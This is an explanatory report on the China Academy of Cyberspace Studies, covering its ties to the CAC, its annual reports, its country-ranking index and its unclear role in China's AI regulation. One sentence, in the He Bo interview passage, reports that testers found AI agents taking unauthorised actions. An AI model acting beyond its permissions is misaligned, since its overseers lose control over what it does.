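# The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and its research on AI governance

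## What is the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, and whom does it serve?

The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies (中国网络空间研究院), founded in 2015, is a research institute in Beijing that belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It does policy research for the CAC and leads the writing of two annual reports on the internet in China and abroad. For years it also ranked countries in its own index. People who follow AI governance usually come across the academy because of the CAC, which writes and enforces many of China's rules on AI. The academy also made foreign news in May 2024, when it announced a large language model trained partly on the political doctrine of Xi Jinping, China's president and the leader of its Communist Party.

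The academy has a stable Chinese name but goes by several names in English. The translated reports, which the publisher Springer sells abroad, have "Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies" on the cover, as with *China Internet Development Report 2018*. "China Cyberspace Research Institute" and "Chinese Academy of Cyberspace" also refer to the academy. Anyone searching for its work will get better results with the name in Chinese characters.

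### The chain of authority

The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, sits at the top. It began as a "leading small group", the Party's term for a task force of senior leaders, and first met in February 2014. *Information control 2.0* (Alsabah, 2016), a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, reports that some 15 Party and state authorities had shared responsibility for the internet before then, and that Xi once compared the situation to a sea ruled by nine dragons. The group had 22 members at the time of the study, including the governor of the central bank and the head of the propaganda department. In March 2018 the leadership made it a permanent commission.

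The CAC is the commission's standing staff. It is one office with two names. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网信办 for short), and its state name is the CAC (国家网信办). The editors' note above Zhuang Rongwen's *把握数智发展时代潮流 促进网络空间命运与共* (2026), an essay on international cooperation in cyberspace, identifies him as director of both the Party and state offices and a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. In practice, the same officials prepare the commission's business and issue binding regulations to companies, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two jobs apart.

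Sources disagree about when the CAC began. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, dates it to May 2011, when the government set up a State Internet Information Office. Alsabah gives 2013. Both dates make sense because the 2011 office answered to the State Council's information office at first and came under Xi a few years later, when he made it the staff of his new leading group.

The office had much narrower responsibilities then than it does now. Alsabah judged that, as of 2016, it was effective at censorship and propaganda and weak at nearly everything else. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handled industrial policy, the police ministry handled cybercrime, and the CAC did little more on artificial intelligence than post reports on its website. The academy therefore began under a regulator with hardly any role in AI, and became relevant to AI governance as the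 regulator's responsibilities grew.

The academy is one step below the CAC. The fullest English-language outline of this structure is the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021), a directory by an association of American companies that trade with China. It lists fourteen bureaus inside the CAC and eight affiliated institutions, including the academy, a centre that takes public reports of illegal content and another that handles the CAC's logistics. The difference between a bureau and an affiliate matters when assessing the academy's influence, because the Bureau of Policies and Regulations drafts regulations while the academy supplies research. A rule can pass from draft to publication without any visible sign of whether the academy supplied research for it.

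### Founding, mandate and people

The Party's Central Committee and the CAC approved the academy's creation, and the defence ministry's news site carried the notice of its formal establishment on 25 January 2015. The academy's description of itself has changed little since. The publisher's blurb for the academy's *China Internet Development Report 2019* describes it as "directly affiliated" to the CAC and hoping to become a leading institute of its kind in China and the world. According to the blurb, it offers support in "theories, researches, intelligence and technology" for strategic planning, policy decisions, project construction and technical innovation. "Intelligence" here most likely translates a Chinese word for brainpower, since the business council's version of the mandate has "talent support" instead.

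That support covers cybersecurity and "informatization", the official term for spreading digital technology through the economy and government. The academy exists to help the CAC, and through it the commission, make decisions and plans. The academy's mandate does not include advising the public or independently assessing the regulator's policies.

Its departments follow the same lines. The blurb for the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet Development Report 2017* lists four research institutes inside the academy:

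- online content construction
- cybersecurity
- informatization
- international cyberspace governance

"Content construction" means producing and promoting material the Party approves of, as opposed to taking down material it doesn't. Xi has used the phrase together with stronger positive publicity online. No institute on the list is dedicated to AI, but the list is old and the academy may well have reorganised since.

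Yang Shuzhen was the academy's first president. Xia Xueping held the post in 2022 and Wang Jiang by November 2024. The current president is harder to identify. Xinhuanet's *《中国互联网发展报告2026》和《世界互联网发展报告2026》蓝皮书发布* (2026), the announcement of this year's two reports, quotes only an unnamed "responsible comrade" of the academy. As of April 2021, the director of the CAC's Bureau of Policies and Regulations, which drafts the regulator's rules, was also called Yang Shuzhen, written with the same three characters. This is probably the same person, which would mean that someone who had run the academy also ran the drafting bureau, a hint of how close the academy and the regulator are.

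The academy has also drawn on outside scholars. The author's note to Shen (2016), *网络安全博弈与中美战略关系稳定*, a paper on cybersecurity and the stability of relations between China and the United States, lists Shen Yi as a specially appointed researcher of the academy. Shen, a specialist in cyber diplomacy, held his main post at Fudan University in Shanghai, as deputy director of its centre for cyberspace governance. It is unclear how many such researchers the academy has had or what it asks of them.

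Since March 2022 the academy has also hosted a magazine, *Zhongguo Wangxin* (中国网信, roughly "China Cyberspace Affairs"). Judging by its autumn 2026 issues, it is closer to a house organ for the CAC than to a research journal. Zhuang's essay first ran in the October issue. The November issue carried the magazine's own commentary, *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a long piece marking one year since Xi addressed the Politburo on governing the "online ecosystem". The CAC then reprinted it on its website. Most of it explains Xi's remarks: the Party leads, the government manages, companies carry out their duties, and users discipline themselves. It mentions AI early on, as a technology that both helps with this work and makes it harder. Articles like these are good evidence of what the CAC's leadership wants its officials to think, but poor evidence of what the academy's researchers have found, so readers should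 check who signed a piece before attributing a quotation from it to the academy.

Outside analysts have written little about the academy as an institution. The US-China Business Council calls it the CAC's think tank, which is fair if the term isn't taken to imply independence. The council cites the CAC's website as its source, so the label is less of an outside judgement than it seems. Alsabah's 2016 organisation chart shows nine offices and three subordinate centres but omits the academy, which was then more than a year old. Alsabah pieced the chart together from state media because the CAC was "very tight-lipped about its internal structure". That secrecy probably explains the omission, which is therefore weak evidence of the academy's importance or lack of it.

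None of these descriptions, official or foreign, includes a budget or a headcount. Outsiders also can't see the institute's internal advice, which is a larger gap. Its mandate is to support decisions, so it presumably writes memos for the people who make them, and those memos would be the best evidence of what it contributes. Outsiders have only its books, its magazine and whatever its researchers sign in public.

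### Three institutes it is often confused with

Several other Chinese bodies with similar names and long acronyms publish on the same subjects, and two of them have the same parent.

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a CAC affiliate like the academy, produces the standard statistics on how many people in China are online and administers basic internet resources such as the country's domain names. It also researches internet policy in China and abroad to advise and support policymakers, a role almost the same as the academy's.

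CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, watches for attacks, issues warnings and coordinates the response to security incidents. It moved to the CAC in the 2018 reorganisation, so older material correctly places it under a different ministry. 北京互联网应急中心's *国家计算机网络应急技术处理协调中心北京分中心2017年度公开招聘人员公告* (2017), a recruitment notice from its Beijing branch, describes CNCERT as directly subordinate to the industry ministry.

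The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the institute most easily mistaken for the academy in English, but it belongs to the industry ministry. It works on telecommunications, technical standards and the AI industry. CAICT and the ministry share staff. For example, ITU's *Wang Jian*, a biography on the International Telecommunication Union's website, lists one official as both a deputy director of department at CAICT and head of an office in a ministry secretariat. A CAICT white paper on AI therefore comes from the industry ministry's side of the government and does not represent the CAC's view.

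### The World Internet Conference

The academy releases its annual reports at the Wuzhen Summit, a yearly meeting first held in 2014 in a canal town in Zhejiang province, south-west of Shanghai. In its early years the event was called simply the World Internet Conference, and the CAC and the provincial government were clearly its hosts. CNNIC's *China Internet Museum Debuts at World Internet Conference* (2016) reports that the CAC's first director, Lu Wei, and the Party secretary of Zhejiang together unveiled a museum of the Chinese internet at the second meeting, in December 2015. The audience included Zhuang, then one of Lu's deputies, and the provincial governor, Li Qiang, who later became China's premier.

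On 12 July 2022 the conference became an organisation. The World Internet Conference (WIC) is now an international body with headquarters in Beijing, and the Wuzhen Summit is its annual meeting. A biographical note that the organisation put out, World Internet Conference's *Jiang Xiaojuan* (2024), lists six initiators:

| Initiator | What it is |
|---|---|
| GSMA | The mobile operators' global trade association |
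| CNCERT | The CAC's incident-response centre |
| CNNIC | The CAC's internet statistics and resources centre |
| Alibaba | Chinese technology company |
| Tencent | Chinese technology company |
| Zhijiang Lab | Research laboratory in Zhejiang |

The academy is not on the list, but its parent, the CAC, is represented indirectly through two affiliates among the six. Only GSMA is based outside China. The WIC has the legal status of an international organisation, but governments did not found it by treaty, as they did the United Nations agencies.

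As far as the public record shows, the academy is connected to the WIC through the two reports. Xinhuanet, republishing a text from the CAC's WeChat account, credits the academy with leading the writing and calls the reports an important research result of the WIC. The cover of the 2018 China volume names the academy as author and has the subtitle "Blue Book of World Internet Conference." The academy writes the reports, which are presented at the conference and carry its name. The founders' list and the announcement do not make clear whether the academy also holds any office within the WIC, such as a part in its secretariat.

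The overlap extends to the academy's magazine, which was the first to print the essay by Zhuang, the regulator's director. Guangming Online, the website of a Party newspaper, republished it on 3 November 2026, the day before this year's reports came out in Wuzhen. Guangming took the text from the WIC's WeChat account.

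## What do its annual reports contain, and how does its index rank countries?

The academy's two annual reports are the *China Internet Development Report* and the *World Internet Development Report*. Both are "blue books", a common Chinese label for an institute's annual review of a field. The academy first released them at the Wuzhen Summit in December 2017 and has done so every year since, most recently on 4 November 2026. Until at least 2024, the world report included a ranking of countries, the World Internet Development Index, which got most of the foreign attention.

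### Who writes them

Many other bodies contribute to the books. Xie (2017), in *China, World 2017 Internet Development reports released*, names CNNIC, CAICT and the State Information Center among the contributors to the first pair. For the third pair, China Daily (2019) lists eight co-drafters: CNCERT, CAICT, an emergency response team for industrial control systems, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and four universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, so the books do not come only from the CAC's side of government. Zhong (2023), in *China's Vibrant Internet Development Benefits World*, reports that the academy also had help from Chinese government departments and foreign think tanks in 2023, but does not name the think tanks.

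The regulator, the CAC, remains closely connected to the academy's work. A deputy head of the bureau that drafts the CAC's rules attended the 2019 press conference with the academy's president.

### What is in them

The 2018 China volume and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet Development Report 2023* (2025) follow nearly the same plan. The table lists their chapters side by side.

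| Chapter | China report, 2018 | World report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information infrastructure | Information infrastructure |
| 2 | Network information technology | Information technology |
| 3 | Digital economy | Digital economy |
| 4 | Opening up government data | Digital government |
| 5 | "Cleaner cyberspace" | Internet media |
| 6 | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| 7 | Internet law | Rule by law in cyberspace |
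| 8 | International cyberspace governance | International cyberspace governance |
| 9 | (none) | China's contributions to world internet development |

The two books differ most in their fifth chapters. In the China book, this chapter covers positive publicity, laws on online content, enforcement campaigns and the duties of companies, which are the CAC's core business. In the world book, it covers media trends. The world book's last chapter covers what China has done for the rest of the world.

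The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says in the foreword to the 2018 China volume that the book's theoretical basis is Xi's "strategic thoughts on cyber power" and that its aims are comprehensiveness, accuracy and objectivity. The chapter titles reflect the theoretical basis more than the aims, since all eight describe progress ("accelerated", "steady", "improved"). Some subheadings mention problems, such as the "serious situation" in cybersecurity and the "endless emergence" of online fraud, but the book is a poor source on policies that failed.

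The annual reports now cover AI at much greater length. The 2018 China volume had about two pages on AI applications, alongside blockchain and quantum technology. Xinhuanet lists China's progress in AI policy, industrial use and safety as one of the 2026 edition's three main features. The other two are Xi's guidance and how regions and ministries are carrying out the new five-year plan. The 2026 world report also has AI as a main theme, along with summaries of internet development on five continents.

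The English editions come out well after the Chinese ones. Springer published the early translations jointly with a Beijing publisher, the Publishing House of Electronics Industry. The first world report took about nine months to appear in English. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *World Internet Development Report 2018* (2020) and *World Internet Development Report 2019* (2021) each took about a year and a half. The 2023 world report came out in February 2025 with a different publisher, Sciendo. Such delays are a more serious problem for chapters on AI than for chapters on broadband, and anyone who needs current material will have to use the Chinese editions.

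### Whose figures are they?

Most of the numbers in the blue books come from outside the academy. According to its foreword, the 2018 China volume uses data collected from government agencies, industry and research institutes.

The China report is easily confused with CNNIC's statistical reports, which are closer to primary data. CNNIC has surveyed internet use since 1997 and publishes the results twice a year. Its latest report, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), covers basic internet resources, user numbers, applications, generative AI and small businesses, according to its preface. The academy's annual China report also covers law, content policy, security and diplomacy. Officials presenting the 2023 edition said that 1.079 billion people in China, or 76.4 percent of the population, were online. Those figures almost certainly come from CNNIC, so it is the better source to cite for them.

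The 2024 books drew on a wider range of sources. Global Times' *China ranks 2nd in global internet development* (2024) attributes a count of more than 38,000 Chinese patent applications in generative AI to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and China's 25 percent share of the world's quantum computing companies to a report by the firm ICV. It attributes the figure of 889 million 5G phones in China to "CACS data", meaning the academy's. The academy presumably got that figure from the operators or the industry ministry, since it doesn't run a phone network.

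Some of the borrowed figures need checking. *Blaubücher der Welt-Internet-Konferenz 2026 veröffentlicht* (2026), a German-language news item from China's state radio, reports from this year's world book that AI could add $22.3 trillion to the world economy by 2030, or 3.7 percent of global GDP. But $22.3 trillion is 3.7 percent of about $600 trillion, which is roughly five times the world's annual output. The figure is probably a cumulative total over several years, perhaps from a commercial forecast. The item also gives figures from the China book, including a Chinese market for companies' AI agents of 21.2 billion yuan in 2025, and daily use of 140 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) in March 2026.

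The academy's own contribution is its two indexes. One ranks countries and the other ranks China's 31 provincial-level regions.

### How the index works

The index combines many different measurements into one score for each country or region. China Daily's *每日一词∣世界互联网发展指数 Global Internet Development Index* (2020) lists six first-level indicators for that year: infrastructure, innovation capacity, industrial development, internet application, cybersecurity and governance. These were divided into 17 second-level indicators and then into 33 third-level ones, and the index covered 48 countries and regions.

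By 2023 the index covered 52 countries and had new headings: infrastructure, technology and innovation, the digital economy, digital government, cybersecurity, and a country's part in governing cyberspace internationally. Some of these are old headings renamed, but digital government is a different subject from internet application, the heading it seems to have replaced. China had ranked first on internet application in 2018.

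The academy's public summaries include neither the weights nor the method for putting the indicators on a common scale. An index with this structure usually works as follows. Take an indicator *i*, such as the share of people online, and let $r_{ic}$ be the raw figure for country *c*. The compiler first rescales it to run from 0, for the worst country, to 1, for the best:

$$x_{ic} = \frac{r_{ic} - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

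The score is then the weighted sum of all the rescaled indicators, where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1:

$$S_c = 100 \sum_{i=1}^{33} w_i \, x_{ic}$$

In a three-level index, the weight of a bottom-level indicator is its share of its group, multiplied by the group's share of its heading and the heading's share of the whole index. For example, if an indicator makes up half of its group, the group makes up a third of its heading, and the heading makes up a sixth of the index, the indicator counts for one thirty-sixth of the score.

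This is the textbook form, but the academy may use a variant. In 2023, Pakistan placed between 40th and 47th of 52 under every heading but still scored 41.82, presumably out of 100. Plain rescaling from 0 to 1 would probably give such a country a lower score, so the academy may set a floor or compress the differences in some other way.

China Daily reported in 2019 that the academy used the Analytic Hierarchy Process for its provincial ranking, and it probably weights its world index the same way. In this method, experts compare the criteria two at a time and say how much more one matters than the other. If they judge infrastructure three times as important as governance, and those are the only two criteria, the weights are 75 and 25 percent. With more criteria, the judgements go into a matrix $A$, and the weights are the vector $w$ that solves $Aw = \lambda_{\max} w$, where $\lambda_{\max}$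 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. A further check shows whether the experts contradicted themselves. The mathematics is sound, but the weights depend on the opinions of the experts chosen.

### Results

| Year | Countries | First | Second | Next places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | United States | China | South Korea, Japan, United Kingdom |
| 2018 | 45 | United States | China | United Kingdom, Singapore, Sweden and Norway near the top, order unclear |
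| 2019 | 48 | United States | China | South Korea, United Kingdom, France |
| 2020 | 48 | United States | China | Germany, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| 2023 | 52 | United States | China | Singapore, Netherlands, South Korea |
| 2024 | 52 | United States | China | South Korea, Finland, Singapore |

The top two countries never change, but the ranks below them change a lot. Germany ranked third and the United Kingdom fourth in 2020, but neither is in the 2023 top ten listed in CGTN's *BRI boosts internet development in less developed countries* (2023). Neither country's internet can have declined that much in three years. The likelier cause is the academy's repeated changes to its method. It added countries in 2018, announced an "optimized" algorithm in 2019 and had new headings by 2023. A country's rise or fall between editions is therefore weak evidence of change in that country.

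The academy's record of which countries it has covered is also inconsistent. Aaj English TV's *Pakistan ranks 45th in world internet development index* (2023) relays a Chinese report that Pakistan entered the evaluation for the first time that year. But South China Morning Post's *US tops world in internet development, with China in second place* places Pakistan at the bottom of the 2018 list with Cuba and Ethiopia. Either the 2023 claim is wrong, or Pakistan dropped out of the index in between and its earlier inclusion was overlooked.

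### How much do the weights matter?

The weights probably make little difference to Pakistan's overall rank. In 2023 it ranked 47th for infrastructure, 43rd for technology and innovation, 42nd for the digital economy, 45th for digital government, 45th for cybersecurity and 40th for international governance. Putting all the weight on any one of these headings would have placed it between 40th and 47th. Its actual rank, 45th, is slightly worse than the average of the six, 43.7. This can happen because the index adds up scores, not ranks, so a country with a high score under one heading can rank above a country that is weak in all of them.

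Countries in the middle of the ranking are more exposed to changes in the index's weights. *China makes moves in digital culture market* (Li and Chen, 2024) reports that China, in 2nd place, scored 69 in 2024. That is about 27 points more than Pakistan scored in 45th place the year before, or roughly 0.6 of a point per place. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different editions, but if countries are that close together, a small change in weights could move one of them several places.

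The top places in the 2018 ranking depended heavily on the mix of categories in the index. The United States led on innovation, industry and security but came eighth on governance, behind countries such as the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. China came first on internet application but ninth on governance.

The choice between national totals and per-person measures probably matters most for China. Yicai Global (2017) reports that the academy combined the two from the start, and that its president at the time called this more objective. China's lead on internet application in 2018 was partly due to totals, such as the number of people online and the size of the online shopping market.

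Even a modest weight on totals can put a very large country ahead of one where a larger share of people are online. Suppose a heading has only two indicators, the number of internet users and the share of people online, and a country's score on each is its figure as a percentage of the higher one. In 2023, China had 1.079 billion users and 76.4 percent of its people online. Against an imaginary country of 5.5 million people with 97 percent online, China would score 100 on users and about 79 on share, while the small country would score 0.5 and 100. With equal weights, China would lead by 89 to 50, and it would stay ahead unless the weight on total users fell below about 18 percent.

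Totals are a reasonable measure of a country's power in technology and markets, while shares and averages are better for measuring what an ordinary person can get. A headline about "internet development" can mislead readers into thinking that a ranking based on totals measures what an ordinary person can get.

### How other rankings compare

The ICT Development Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, measures how well ordinary people are connected. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026) covers 159 economies, three times as many as the academy did. The index has 10 indicators in two groups, one for how many people are connected and one for how good and affordable the connection is. They include internet use, household access, mobile coverage, data traffic and affordability, according to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving,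 but gaps remain* (2026). The ITU does not score innovation, industry or governance, so a country could do well on its index without producing any technology. It publishes its method in an annex to a report that anyone may copy and adapt for non-commercial use, which makes its scores far easier to check than the academy's.

The Network Readiness Index is a closer match, since it also tries to measure how countries use digital technology and what they gain from it. The index's 2025 top ten, given in Portulans Institute's *United States, Finland, and Singapore retain top three spots*, includes the United States, Finland, Singapore, Sweden, the Netherlands and South Korea, which were all in the academy's 2023 top ten, but not China. The academy's list is thus fairly conventional apart from China's place, and its use of totals is a plausible reason for that difference.

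Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates political rights, instead assesses obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights in its yearly *Freedom on the Net*. China came last in the 2018 edition, the same autumn that the academy placed it second overall and ninth on governance. Both results can be accurate on their own terms, because Freedom House lowers a country's score for blocking foreign websites, while a governance ranking by the regulator's institute may well give credit for the laws and agencies that do the blocking. South China Morning Post also cites a 2018 speed test by the American project M-Lab, which put China 141st of 200 countries. This is a limited objection to the academy's ranking, because such tests depend on where the servers are. Connections that cross China's border are slower than domestic ones, so the result may be a poor guide to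 the speeds people get on Chinese sites.

### Can a regulator's institute grade its own country?

There is a decent case for trusting the index. The academy has never placed China first. In 2018 it published a mediocre governance result for China, and its president told reporters that the country's development was still imbalanced. In 2024 it conceded that American companies led in developing and commercialising the top large AI models. It also has access to ministries and state institutes that a foreign compiler would struggle to get. China's second place is believable if the ranking is meant to measure national strength in digital technology.

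The case against trusting the index is stronger, mainly because so much of its method isn't public. The academy chooses the headings, the indicators, the countries and presumably the experts. Two of the headings, cybersecurity and governance, cover its parent body's own work. China's steady second place doesn't show that the index is honest either, since that rank suits a government that wants to look both successful and modest. A Chinese index of AI governance, covered in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), has the same top two countries, and China is the only major developing country among its leaders. The agreement could reflect the real state of AI or a shared sense of which result is acceptable.

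The academy's interpretation of its own data also calls for caution. In 2023 it found that internet application in 15 of the 21 developing countries it studied was growing faster than the average for the developed countries it had selected. All 15 were partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, which the academy credited for their faster growth. But countries that start from a low base tend to grow faster anyway, and most developing countries had joined Belt and Road by then. A fair test would compare partners with similar countries that stayed out, and the published summaries include no such comparison.

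The provincial index has a more practical purpose, as an ordinary management tool for a ministry's institute. The Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies' *China Internet Development Report 2021* describes it as an evaluation of each region's "work of cybersecurity and informatization", so it assesses the work of local officials as much as the quality of local networks. From 2019 the academy also published separate rankings for each of the six headings, to encourage regions to improve. The conflict of interest matters less here because Beijing has no obvious reason to favor one province over another.

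### Has the academy dropped the index?

The academy has at least stopped advertising the world ranking. News coverage of the release mentioned China's second place from 2017 to 2020 and again in 2023 and 2024. The summary of the 2025 books in China Daily (2025) doesn't mention an index or ranking, and neither does Xinhuanet's summary of the 2026 books. Guangming Online's later review of ten years of the blue books also omits the index, which is odd because the academy once promoted it as a major innovation.

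The ranking may still exist. The 2026 world report still has a chapter on internet development in representative countries and regions, which is where earlier editions published the index. The academy could have kept the scores there or replaced them with a written account of each region. But the ranking has gone unmentioned for two years, including in the anniversary coverage, so it seems somewhat more likely that the academy quietly dropped it than that the publicity staff overlooked it. Until someone checks the Chinese text of that chapter, 2024 is the last edition whose ranks are safe to cite.

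## What part does it play in China's AI rules?

There is no public evidence that the academy drafted any of the CAC's AI rules, though outsiders can't see its internal advice. The public record consists mainly of its annual reports, which describe existing rules, and a language model it built for internal use.

### The rules

The CAC regulates AI one use at a time. Its first rules, in force since March 2022, cover the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. According to a 2026 overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must file with the regulator any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Rules on "deep synthesis" (media that AI generates or alters) followed in January 2023 and require a digital watermark. The generative AI measures of August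 2023 apply to services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China.

The labelling measures took effect in September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025). They require a label that people can see or hear. They also require a hidden label in the file's data, according to the CAC explanation reposted by zgm.cn (2025). In 2026 the CAC added measures on "human-like interactive services", AI products that imitate a person in conversation. The Supreme People's Court also issued its first guidance on AI disputes that year. Fang Jianzhong, an academic, writes in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that under this guidance a company can't escape liability by pointing out that AI produced the content.

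### How a rule is made

The best outside account of the process is Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, Xi's views and Party ideology, public debate among scholars and companies, and finally the bureaucracy. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Top leaders set the direction but have not had the main role in shaping the rules.

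Work on a regulation starts years before a draft appears. Sheehan found that between 2017 and 2020, regulators used stopgap measures to deal with recommendation algorithms and face-swapping apps while they asked policy analysts and technical organisations close to the government to study other options. An institute like the academy would most naturally contribute at this stage.

The CAC then publishes a draft in its own name and invites comments. Other ministries join for the final version. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), an annotated English version of the algorithm rules, lists "more bureaucracies at the table" first among the changes from the draft.

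| Rule | CAC's draft | Final text signed | In force | Bodies signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 4 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 3 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 7 |

Before the signing, the CAC's leadership approves the text at an internal office meeting. It approved the algorithm rules on 16 November 2021, according to the official order, and the generative AI measures on 23 May 2023. In both cases the signatures came about seven weeks later, presumably because the other ministries had to agree.

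Public comments can change a rule a great deal. The April 2023 draft on generative AI was strict and also covered the development of models, according to *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a paper by a scholar at Kobe University. The July version put much more emphasis on encouraging innovation. It explicitly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), a note for Han Kun's clients, attributes the substantial revision to public feedback. The published documents don't show whose feedback influenced the revision, and an institute inside the CAC could give its views without a public consultation.

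The CAC also publishes expert interpretations (专家解读), signed commentaries that explain to companies what a new rule requires and argue for it. One on the labelling measures describes them as a closed loop in which the company that generates content labels it, platforms check it and users declare what they post. It also cites similar requirements in the European Union, California and South Korea to show that China is acting on a shared international concern.

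### Looking for the academy

An expert interpretation is where the academy's staff would be most likely to leave a name. The best-known candidate in English is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary of March 2022 that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translated. It defends the algorithm rules on four grounds:

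- They join ethics to law. The final text requires companies to set up ethics reviews, which the draft did not.
- They give companies, industry bodies and citizens a part in governing algorithms alongside the state.
- They put heavier duties on algorithms that can influence public opinion, instead of treating all algorithms alike.
- They give security and development equal weight. The commentary describes the filing system as flexible governance that also encourages companies to regulate themselves.

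CSIS credits the CAC as publisher and names no individual author. The piece's focus on legal theory suggests that a law scholar wrote it, but that person could have worked at the academy or at one of many universities. The CAC is the academy's parent body, but that isn't enough reason to credit the academy with the piece.

No academy researcher is known to have signed an interpretation of any of these rules. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because one would most likely appear on the CAC's website or in the academy's own magazine, and ordinary web searches cover both poorly. Checking every issue of the magazine from March 2022 onward might reveal several.

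There is even less evidence of the academy's role in the earlier stages. The orders for the algorithm and generative AI rules list the approving meeting and the ministers who signed, but no drafters or advisers. The closest thing to a link is that the academy's first president probably went on to run the CAC bureau that drafts the CAC's rules. That doesn't show that the academy's research shaped any part of them.

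Other groups' influence has been much clearer. In 2020 a magazine article that drew on work by Chinese labour sociologists caused a public outcry over how delivery apps endangered their couriers. Within a year the draft algorithm rules included provisions on scheduling workers. Technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis", which became the name of the second rule. Sheehan's summary of who shaped the rules lists mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at platform companies, but doesn't mention the academy.

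However, Sheehan's method may understate the influence of bodies like the academy. The study starts from terms and requirements in the finished rules and traces them back, partly through state media. This works well for a company that lobbies in public or a journalist whose article goes viral, but much less well for an institute that sends memos to its own ministry. Scholars, journalists and companies demonstrably influenced the early rules, but the academy's influence is unknown.

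Experts at CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, argue about AI law under their own names, but comparable public arguments by the academy's researchers are hard to find. Yuan and Zhao (2026), in *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发！专访中国信通院何波*, interviewed He Bo, who heads CAICT's internet law research centre, after British testers reported that American AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. He Bo said that the basic legal framework was in place and that the hardest part was getting companies to comply with it. The interview also covered the open legal question of whether AI companies should have to prove that they were not at fault when their systems cause harm.

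### AI in the China reports

What the academy publishes on AI under its own name is mostly in its annual reports, and most of that describes growth. The 2025 China report predicted that AI would spread faster through daily life and industry, according to China Daily (2025). It also credited China with 60 percent of the world's AI patents, according to a second China Daily (2025) article, and with 788 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations a second) of computing power for AI in June 2025.

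The academy's computing figure is consistent with a later one. Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, cites a study by CNNIC, the CAC's statistics centre, which found that capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. That implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. The two institutes may share a source, so the match is better evidence that the academy copied the number correctly than that the number is right. The patent share is based on a count, so it is weak evidence of how good the inventions are.

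News coverage of the 2026 edition has concentrated on a few figures:

| Figure in the 2026 China report | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 | Chinese coverage of the book has the same figure |
| More than 600 million users of generative AI | CNNIC: more than 700 million by mid-2026 |
| 924 generative AI services by June 2026 | CAC: 988 by 30 June 2026 |

The figure of 140 trillion tokens a day appears in the Chinese headline of Ouyang (2026), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿*, so it is not a translation error. German-language state radio also carried the figure and added that usage had grown more than a thousandfold in two years. Divided among 600 million users, it comes to about 233,000 tokens each per day, far more than people read or type in a chat window. Software that companies run, including AI agents, must account for much of the total, so the figure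 is a better measure of computing activity than of how much ordinary people use AI.

The academy's user count is probably just out of date. It may be from the end of 2025, while CNNIC published its figure of more than 700 million in September, five weeks before the academy's book came out.

The academy's figure of 924 services also seems to differ from the official totals because of its date. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), relaying a CAC notice, reports that 988 services had completed their filing by 30 June, 120 of them in May and June, so the total at the end of April was 868. The academy's figure falls between these two totals, which suggests that it counts filings up to around the start of June. By the end of August the total had reached 1,112, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). These totals all exclude the hundreds of apps that run on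 someone else's filed model and register with local offices instead.

The number of filings shows how many services have gone through the regulator's procedure, but not whether they are safe or whether the procedure catches the ones that aren't. Guangming Online's account of the 2026 report is as upbeat about policy as the 2018 volume was, and gives no example of a rule that companies ignored. He Bo and Fang were more candid about compliance. Fang welcomed the court's guidance because victims of AI-related abuse had found it hard to enforce their rights or hold anyone responsible.

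### Which risks does the academy name?

The CAC already regulates most of the risks in the 2026 China report. Guangming Online's account covers data security, data transfers abroad, personal information and the protection of children online. It also mentions people's rights over their name and likeness, online financial harm, and the effect of recommendation algorithms on users' rights and public order. The 2026 world report adds uneven development between regions and a new digital divide. The 2025 world report warned of AI's "risks and challenges", but the coverage gives no detail.

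The CAC lists similar problems in its official questions and answers about the generative AI measures: false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination.

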